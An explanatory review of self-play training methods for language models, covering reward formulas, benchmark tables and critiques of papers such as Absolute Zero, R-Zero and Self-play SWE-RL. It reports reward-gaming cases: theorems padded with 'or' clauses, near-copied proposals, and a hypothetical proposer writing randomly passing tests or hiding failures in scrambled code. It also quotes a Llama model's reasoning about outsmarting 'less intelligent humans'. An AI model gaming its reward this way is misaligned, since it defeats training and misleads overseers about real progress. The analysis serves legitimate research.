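The interpreter also screens proposed tasks. It accepts a task only if the program finishes without an error, returns something, uses no forbidden module, and gives the same output in two separate runs. These checks exclude any program that depends on chance, because comparing outputs would not show whether an answer was right. Later experiments on collapse test what happens when invalid programs get through.

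The store starts with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Before any training, the model uses this example to write four batches of valid tasks. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

### One task from proposal to update

The proposer's prompt contains six earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one. In one example from the paper, the model wrote a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function computes running totals of the list, looks for two that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The interpreter ran the function on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver then had to find an input that gives 1.

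The solver first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so this failed. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1], whose totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1, as required. The proposer had used a different input, but the interpreter ran the function on the solver's answer, got 1 and accepted it. The solver missed a shorter answer, [1, 1].

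The solver attempts each task eight times, and the proposer gets the reward already given for Absolute Zero. In the paper's notation, where r̄_solve is the solve rate, it is

r_propose = 0, if r̄_solve = 0 or r̄_solve = 1

r_propose = 1 − r̄_solve, otherwise

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, the highest reward available.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the most for the hardest task that the solver manages at all. Both descriptions are partly right, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

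(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets no reward. The average reward is highest when *p* is about 0.26. A task that the solver gets right one time in eight gives the proposer an average reward of only about 0.53, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time.

The exact solve rate at which the formula peaks may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi replaced the formula with R-Zero's, which peaks at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

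The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposed task that fails the gate also counts as badly formatted.

The optimiser then compares each reward with the average for the same role and question type. Absolute Zero takes this average across different tasks, whereas GRPO takes it across attempts at the same task. Suppose half of the 64 abduction answers in a batch are right and the other half are wrong but well formatted. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = +1 and each wrong one has −1. The optimiser makes the solver's answer [2, −1, 1], and the reasoning that led to it, more likely. It also makes the proposal more likely if its reward was above the average for abduction proposals. Both updates change the same network.

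With this method, a question that the solver always gets right can still change the network. Under GRPO it would have no effect.

### From code to mathematics

Most experiments used the general and Coder versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The Coder version had extra training on code. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used for training.

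| Starting model | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall average | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 general, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | +7.0 |
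| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | +3.2 |

The researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter models with others of the same size and family that had been trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems. The Coder version scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best of these because it did well in both mathematics and coding. In mathematics alone, three models trained on curated mathematics problems scored higher than the Coder version, the best at 45.8, and in coding the Coder version led by only 0.3 points. The tests used one answer per question, and two of the mathematics sets have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points on those sets. It is safer to say that self-play matched training on curated data than that it did better.

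The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because the training used only questions about code. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated coding problems. The comparison is uneven, because four of the six started from instruction-tuned models that were already much better at mathematics. The two that started from the same Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2, so the self-play tasks do seem to have helped more than curated coding problems.

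Larger models gained more, which suggests the method might keep improving with scale. But the 14-billion-parameter Coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one. It solved none of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before training and 23.3 per cent afterwards. Some of its larger gain may be ability it already had but did not show when tested before training.

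The researchers also saw some worrying reasoning from the Llama model, including a plan for a task meant to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### What the proposer contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time from the general 7-billion model's training.

| Version | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall average |
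|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction questions | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction questions only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 points of the 7-point gain. The rest remained when only the solver role was trained and the proposer just followed its prompt. Showing the proposer earlier tasks made a bigger difference than training it, as did using all three kinds of question. So most of the improvement came from practising on varied questions with exact answers, and little came from learning which questions to ask.

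The questions got harder during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different stages of a run and found lower solve rates on the later ones. But harder questions are not necessarily better practice. Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the proposer further, with little success. Extra rewards for complex or varied programs made no significant difference. When they told the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrote programs that just returned the old function's result, which made the task no harder.

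The researchers also tried removing comments, which sometimes explained what the function did, and global variables, some of which gave away the answer. Removing either one made performance worse. The researchers suggest that the comments made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, and that a solver may still learn from working through a problem whose answer is visible. Running the code confirms that an answer is correct but doesn't show whether finding it took any reasoning.

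### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means nobody supplied questions or answers for the self-play training. The base model had already learned from a large amount of human writing and code. People also wrote instructions asking the proposer for long, multi-step reasoning and suggesting techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming.

The gains depended heavily on the model's earlier training. The same procedure improved the 7-billion-parameter Coder model by 10.2 points but the Llama model of similar size by only 3.2. In mathematics, the Coder model was 3.6 points behind the general Qwen model before the procedure and 0.7 points ahead after it.

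Adding human-written tasks made less difference. Zhao and colleagues also filled the initial store with problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Coding scores started higher than without these problems but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower. Absolute Zero may therefore reduce the need for people to write practice problems, but it does not show that a model can learn to reason without human data.

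### Training from scratch on invented programs

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the pretraining as well. They started with two small networks with random parameters. One, the proposer, writes programs in a very simple language. Its instructions move between memory cells, change their values, repeat steps, and read or output bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Any string of instructions will run, so the system needs no gate to reject invalid programs.

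The second network, the predictor, receives only the programs' output and learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. The next byte in the output is the correct answer at each step.

The researchers first considered rewarding the proposer for output that was hard to predict, but it could then fill the output with random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They chose a reward based on what the predictor has recently been learning:

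reward = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

Here ∇L(y) gives the direction in which training on output *y* would move the predictor's parameters. θ_now is the current parameters, θ_half is the parameters from halfway through the run so far, and P scales each parameter as the optimiser does. The reward is large when training on the new output would move the parameters far along the line of their recent change. Output that the predictor has already mastered would barely move them, and random output should move them in unrelated directions, so both earn little. *CompassPlay* rewards a similar match but needs a set of reference problems for comparison.

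After this training, the predictor was better at predicting bytes from real text, images, speech, music, DNA and code, even though neither network had trained on such data. Its error on each fell steadily as the researchers used more computation. The table gives the error, in bits per byte, for predictors with one million parameters. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would give an error of 8.

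| Type of data | Trained on random programs | Trained on the proposer's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |

The learned proposer makes a large difference here, unlike in Absolute Zero. By round 512, it had also found programs that output the Fibonacci sequence, while none appeared among 164 million programs drawn at random.

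The predictor could also learn a rule from examples in its input, without further training. Given enough examples, it reversed strings almost perfectly and learned to add two numbers. Self-play also made later training on real data faster. A network with 24 million parameters needed 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, and 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million. But the difference in final error was small, and the comparison excludes the computation spent on self-play.

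This kind of practice might teach a predictor that text repeats itself and that brackets come in pairs, but it cannot teach facts about the world, such as the price of electricity in Poland. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see the method as a way to study general patterns, not as a replacement for real data. They got better results on text and code by training on human-designed artificial grammars, although self-play did better on images, music and sound.

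Their experiment made some indirect use of real data, because the researchers chose training settings such as the learning rate by checking the error on web text and DNA. All the networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, calls it "a proof of concept involving small models" in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*. He also says that it disproved the assumption that useful learning requires real-world data. That assumption was already in doubt, since the paper cites a 2025 study by Peter Bloem in which training on the output of random computations improved prediction of real data.

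### Does the base model set the limit?

Absolute Zero starts from a pretrained model, so its training may only bring out answers that the model could already produce. Chae and colleagues test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training could raise the 1 per cent to 50 per cent without enabling the model to solve any new problems.

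They compared the 3-billion and 7-billion Coder models before and after Absolute Zero training, with up to 512 attempts per coding problem and 2,048 per AIME problem. The trained models did better than the untrained ones with few attempts but worse with many. This suggests that self-play made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. The untrained models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, though, so the results do not show that training removed any ability.

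Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, adapted from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They describe each update as multiplying the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* by a weight *w* that depends on its reward:

new probability of y = old probability of y × w(y, x) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its weight, so if the base model gives no probability to any correct answer, training will never produce one. Likewise, training will never lead the proposer to write a question that had a probability of zero at the start.

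Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, which weakens the argument. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, in which one update can multiply their total probability by at most a fixed factor. But small increases compound, so if each update could raise that probability by 5 per cent, the 500 updates in an Absolute Zero run could in principle multiply it by about 39 billion.

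The formula also treats every question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. The formula does not explain how Absolute Zero's mathematics scores could rise even though it never trained on the test questions or others like them. The case for a limit therefore rests mainly on the pass@k results, which cover two models from one family.

However, Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, whose system writes variations on existing problems and improved pass@k even at high *k*. They suggest that varied training tasks may help preserve a model's range. Even if the limit is real, making a rare correct answer common is useful, since few users have time to check 2,000 attempts.

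According to Chae and colleagues, a system could get past the limit by exploring deliberately, by learning from answers it did not generate itself, or by using a different base model or new tools. In OpenAI's robot arm work, Bob learned from answers it had not generated by imitating Alice's path after failing. Absolute Zero could do something similar, because the proposer's input is a known correct answer to every abduction question, but it never trains the solver on that input when the solver fails.

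## Proofs and software repositories: when the verifier is exact but the tasks may be useless

A formal verifier can prove that a program behaves correctly for every input it has to handle, whereas running the program shows only what it does with one input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-play system on such a verifier. The proposer writes specifications, and the solver writes Rust programs to meet them.

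A specification states which inputs a program must handle and what must be true of its output. For a sorting program, it might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before. The solver writes the program and supporting proof steps, and a tool called Verus checks them. Verus is *sound*, meaning that any program it accepts meets its specification. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this, because a wrong program may pass them all.

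Even a sound verifier checks only what the specification requires. The sorting specification above doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, so Verus would correctly accept a program that always returns an empty list. The solver would learn nothing about sorting from writing that program.

### Proposing and checking specifications

The main pool starts with 274 problems translated from Dafny, another language for verified programs. In each round, the solver attempts every problem ten times. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on at most one accepted program per problem. They avoid methods such as GRPO, which train the model against failed attempts, because Verus sometimes rejects a correct program.

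The proposer's parameters never change. It receives a prompt containing twelve earlier specifications, three from each of four difficulty levels, and writes a new one at a given level. The levels depend on the solver's current solve rate: easy means at least 80 per cent, medium means 20 to 80 per cent, hard means below 20 per cent, and impossible means zero. The examples and their labels change as the solver improves.

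A gate removes duplicates and uses Verus to check that each specification is well formed. Of the unique proposals, 47.7 per cent passed this check. Admitting the rest would have more than doubled the computation spent on attempts without affecting the results, because no program can satisfy a malformed specification. The gate does not check whether any program can satisfy a well-formed one, or whether writing that program would be useful practice.

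### Results on verified Rust

Wilf and colleagues tested a small model (3 billion parameters) on the translated problems and on verified versions of two standard programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The prompting column gives results for AlphaVerus, an earlier system that received 50 worked examples and no training.

| Starting problems | Test problems | Prompting | Repeated training, no new problems | Self-play |
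|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | MBPP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| Translated | HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Translated | Translated | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from the fourth row, where the comparison training did worse than prompting. In the last three rows, the model also practised on the specifications in the test, though not on human-written solutions. The first two rows are therefore a better guide to what it could do with unseen problems. In those rows, self-play solved 2.3 and 1.5 times as many problems as training without new ones.

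Raising the number of specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the score on the translated problems from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent. Spreading them over several rounds helped even more. A thousand specifications over five rounds gave 42.3 per cent, compared with 28.0 for 4,000 in a single round. Some of that difference must come from the repeated training itself, which raised the score even without new problems.

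The researchers also removed parts of the system and averaged the results over nine measures.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3 |
| Training on all attempts, right or wrong | 27.9 |
| Same examples in every proposer prompt | 38.7 |
| No difficulty labels in the proposer's prompt | 40.9 |

Checking the solutions mattered most. Without it, the MBPP score in the first row of the earlier table fell to 11.3 per cent, about what the model scored with no new problems.

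Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average by only 5.6 per cent, although Wilf and colleagues call difficulty-aware proposal essential. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts at supposedly easy problems and 36 per cent of attempts at supposedly hard ones. Changing the examples had a larger effect, perhaps partly because it produced about two and a half times as many unique problems. The experiment doesn't separate the benefits of variety and quantity.

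### From the Self-play Theorem Prover to a third role

In mathematics, the language Lean can check proofs just as strictly. The Self-play Theorem Prover, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma published in 2025, was an early system of this kind for language models. Its proposer starts from theorems that the solver has already proved. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the proposer writes theorems just beyond the solver's current ability, and the solver works on these and on the original training theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the proposed theorems tended to settle on a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

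Dong and Ma also wrote *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* with three other researchers. It studies how many theorems in a fixed, difficult set a system can prove if it trains for long enough. The set has 3,323 theorems that software had translated into Lean, mostly from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics. Translation errors can make a theorem false, so the researchers checked for false theorems by having an existing prover try to prove the negation of each one. They also removed easy theorems and any that a language model judged unprovable.

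Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

1. For each target theorem still unsolved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A *Guide*, which is a judge of tasks instead of attempts, scores each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity.

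The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty reward is 1 − *s*, as in Absolute Zero, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the solve rate *s* is among the highest 30 per cent in the batch. The Guide's score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

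Suppose a proposed theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises. The Guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves the theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75 and the proposer gets 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 before the rewards are rescaled. The formula penalizes a cluttered conclusion more than irrelevance. If the same theorem ended in a convoluted list of unrelated alternatives, the reward would be zero at any solve rate, but a simple theorem unrelated to the target can still get 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 from the Guide, out of a possible 8.

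### How degenerate theorems earned a reward

Without the Guide, after about 4 million attempts by the solver, the proposer began to write theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set.

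A likely reason is that "A or B or C" is true whenever one of its parts is true. The proposer can keep adding parts without making the theorem false, and each addition gives the solver more to sort through. Lean correctly accepts the proofs, and the solve rate is within the rewarded range. Without the Guide, the solver had far more provable theorems to train on, yet it proved fewer targets.

To compare the versions, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

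R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here *C* is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid sets where the rise occurs, and *B* sets how steep it is. The limit *A* is an estimate of the share the system would eventually prove.

| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full system | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| No Guide, proposer not trained | Worse than both versions above, better than reinforcement learning alone |
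| No Guide, proposer not shown the target theorems | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

The Guide's contribution is small. The full system was ahead throughout training, but its estimated limit was only 1.6 points higher than without the Guide, and the estimate varied by 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a much larger difference. A proposer that wrote theorems of suitable difficulty without seeing a target added nothing.

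The Guide's judgement also came partly from the researchers, who did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the proposed theorems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. Because the Guide does not learn during training, it might not penalise a new flaw that a proposer finds later. The researchers expect harder problems to need a Guide that does learn.

### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

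The main run lasted more than 230 rounds and produced more than 6 billion tokens. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the estimated limit of the best reinforcement-learning method in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7 per cent higher. It overtook the Self-play Theorem Prover after about a million attempts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the target theorems in 4 million attempts. Self-play proved nearly 10 per cent of them in 8 million attempts. The comparison favours self-play, which had twice as many attempts and was tested on theorems chosen because the other method had failed to prove them. Still, self-play made progress on them from the start, which suggests that the extra attempts don't fully explain the result.

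The 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one trained on the same theorems for 200 rounds, and its total counted every theorem it proved in any round. The result is good evidence that self-play can help a small model solve a chosen list of hard problems, but little evidence of how well that model would prove unfamiliar theorems.

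A proposer could also fail if the solver's attempts became too alike. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its proofs soon varied so little that usually all eight attempts at a theorem succeeded or all eight failed. The proposer then had almost no rewarded theorems to learn from, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. The method that worked trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it solved in at most half its attempts.

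### Copies and theorems of little importance

Measuring usefulness more directly doesn't remove the problem. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems, but its proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and its reward used that theorem's proof instead of the reference problems. The proposer learned to copy the starting theorem, often changing only the names. Near-copies made up 96 per cent of the eligible proposals by round 75.

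The researchers stopped this by multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording. Near-copies fell below 0.5 per cent, and the system needed 40 per cent less computation than with a difficulty reward to reach the same coverage. After 150 rounds, however, it had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, a difference too small to mean much with one run of each.

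Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They show that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. Most of these theorems may be artificial or unimportant, so Chen and Li add a measure of diversity that steers the proposer away from theorems whose positions in the network are too similar. Their result supports the idea that variety matters, but a varied set of theorems can still be useless for a particular purpose.

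### Planting bugs in real software

Software repositories offer another way to keep tasks useful, because people wrote the code for a purpose. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta to break and repair real software. The proposer receives a repository with everything needed to run it, but no list of tests or known bugs. It has to explore the code to find out how to run the tests.

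The proposer then introduces a bug and, in a separate set of changes, deletes or weakens tests that would catch it. For example, it might remove the handling of leap years from a calendar program, along with the tests for 29 February. The solver receives the broken program and the missing tests, which serve as its specification. A repair succeeds if all the selected tests pass.

Before the solver sees a task, software checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail once the bug is added, and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. It also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug and the task is invalid. To prevent cheating, the researchers erase the repository's history before the solver starts and restore the original tests before they score its repair.

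The proposer's reward follows Absolute Zero's, with penalties:

- −1 if the task fails a check;
- −0.8 if the solve rate *s* is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

One successful repair in eight gives 0.775, while five in eight gives −0.125. The solver's failed repairs also become new tasks. These "higher-order" bugs are closer to the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something.

### Gains on software benchmarks

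After 150 training steps, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 more complex ones. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary English, but the solver saw no such descriptions during self-play. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of the same model on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this version throughout training.

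OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that the tests for many of the hardest problems rejected correct solutions. In July 2026 it also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. These flaws make absolute scores on both benchmarks hard to interpret. They affect the comparison between the two training methods less, because both methods started from the same model and were tested on the same problems.

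The type of bug affected how well training worked. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the proposer mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked least well. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing those removals with bugs made by undoing past changes recorded in the repository worked best.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty made almost no difference, as a version that rewarded any valid bug did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that one noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse, so fresh tasks helped. These results, like the small effect of the difficulty labels on verified Rust, suggest that new and varied tasks matter more than hitting an exact solve rate.

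### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

The proposer cannot change the proof checker in Lean, but in the software system it chooses the tests and writes the script that runs them, which gives it more ways to control its own reward. Wei and colleagues work out how a very capable proposer might use them.

With eight attempts per bug, the proposer's average reward is highest when the solver's true chance of success is about 20 per cent. A proposer could achieve this rate by writing a test that passes at random one time in five. Requiring repeatable results would not prevent this, because the test could calculate a number from the text of the submitted code and pass a fifth of the possible values. The same code would then always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail by chance. Even with fixed tests, the proposer could hide a random failure in the program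 and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it.

In each case, the proposer gets the highest average reward it can, and the solver has nothing to learn. The paper does not report that its model did any of this, and the strategies may require the model to understand how its training works. Even without control over the tests, the proposer can stay with one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty, as in Noam Brown's example of multiplying ever longer numbers. In software, it could hide the same type of bug in more and more confusing code.

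Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and stopping before it learns strategies like these. Self-Guided Self-Play has nearly the opposite aim, adding a judge, the Guide, so that training can run longer. A judge may extend the useful part of training, but the small gain from the Guide is not strong evidence that it can do so indefinitely.

### What real repositories supply

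Wei and colleagues argue that someone with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not the knowledge contained in real software. For example, a repository contains evidence about how a payment system should handle refunds and which mistakes its developers tend to make, neither of which is determined by the rules of the language.

The repository contains both tests and a working version of the program. The proposer starts from code that passes the tests and then breaks it, so at least one repair exists, namely the original code. The tests record behaviour that somebody cared about enough to check. The system needs no human-written bug reports, but it depends on human-written code and tests, and it cannot use a repository with too few working tests.

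Bugs planted in real code can still be unrealistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model plant and fix bugs in short programs with human-written solutions. Tests checked that each bug broke the program and that each repair worked. As the proposer's bugs kept getting harder, repair rates on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

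The researchers then added 900 reference bugs from people and language models. They sometimes gave the solver one of these in place of a generated bug, and rewarded the proposer for edits similar to the reference set. Compared with plain self-play, this doubled the repair rate on bugs from language models, a gain of 11 percentage points, and added 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited. The experiment shows that examples can keep training close to a known target. Because the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, it does not test whether the solver can repair unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

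A consultancy's archive could supply realistic subjects for market studies in much the same way. But it has no tests that would fail if a proposer removed the demand forecast from the heat-pump study, or pass once the solver wrote a good replacement.

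## R-Zero and controlled tests of collapse: majority vote in place of a verifier

When no program can check an answer, a system can still count how often the solver repeats it. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases a complete proposer–solver loop on that count.

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn. In the first half of a round, the solver stays fixed while the proposer learns to write mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times. Suppose five answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 18. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label without any check that it is correct. The agreement is 0.5, so the question's reward is 1, the highest possible.

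To compute the repetition penalty, software groups the questions in a batch that share much of their wording. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch, so if a group makes up a quarter of the batch, each of its questions loses 0.25 from its reward.

In the second half of the round, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the majority label and 0 for any other.

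R-Zero uses agreement among the solver's answers in place of the solve rate, but answers can disagree because a question is ambiguous rather than difficult. Ambiguous questions often produce many different answers, and the gate's lower limit removes some of these questions. When Huang and colleagues removed the gate, the average score on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7, and the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4. Removing the repetition penalty instead lowered the mathematics average more, to 45.8.

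### Rising scores and falling label accuracy

The table tracks a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy twice, on different samples of questions, checking the labels first against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then against answers from Google's Gemini.

| Stage | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Labels that match GPT-4o | Labels that match Gemini |
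|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds, and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama rose from 26.6 to 29.3. Some figures differ by up to a point between the paper's tables, so small differences mean little. Training the proposer seems to matter more than it did in Absolute Zero. The smaller Qwen model scored 3.7 points higher after the first round with a trained proposer than after practice on an untrained proposer's questions, though the difference was only 1.5 points for the larger Qwen model.

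R-Zero also scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics when both were trained from the same four base models. But R-Zero trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained on code, so the difference doesn't show that a majority vote provides a better training signal than a Python interpreter.

The labels got worse because the questions got harder. The solver from round 1 agreed with GPT-4o on 59 per cent of the first round's questions but only 47 per cent of the third round's. GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they fall steadily in both columns.

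The mathematics score was still rising in round 3, even though about half the labels were wrong when judged against Gemini's answers. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 per cent were right. They suspect that training on self-generated text reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases. That is possible, but the comparison can't rule out that small models tolerate fewer wrong labels.

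Using separate networks for the proposer and solver helped. When one network played both roles, its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. By the third round, only about a third of its labels were correct. A single network may be overconfident about questions it generated.

### Gains that do not need correct labels

Self-Questioning Language Models (Chen et al.) applies the same idea on a smaller scale and gives a clue to how a model can improve on poor labels. People supply a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. One network with 3 billion parameters acts as both proposer and solver.

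Chen and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for putting its answers in the required format. The table shows the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

On linear equations, 11 of the 16 points gained required no information about which answers were right. On multiplication, the majority vote made a much larger difference, although the format reward's results varied widely across its three runs. The R-Zero experiments have no format-reward control, so it is hard to say how much of their first-round gain came from better mathematics.

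The proposer's questions became harder. It began with sums like 563 + 247 − 189, and twenty steps later it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answer to the second is 235.6923…, and because its decimals never end, two solvers that calculate correctly but round differently could count as disagreeing, which would make the question look harder than it is.

### When most answers share an error

A majority vote helps if the majority is right. Suppose the solver answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the correct answer 4 times. Pu and colleagues use a version of the self-consistency reward in which each answer's reward is the fraction of the group that agrees with it. Each wrong answer therefore receives 12/16 = 0.75, and each correct answer receives 4/16 = 0.25. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which the table compares with those a verifier would produce.

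| Answer | Attempts | Agreement reward | Advantage | Verifier's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Truth | 4 | 0.25 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

The two sets of advantages are exact opposites. R-Zero's simpler rule gives 1 to the majority answer and 0 to the rest. Because GRPO rescales rewards, this rule produces the same advantages here as the agreement reward. Each update makes the error more common. Once all 16 attempts contain it, every advantage is zero, and training on this question can no longer correct it.

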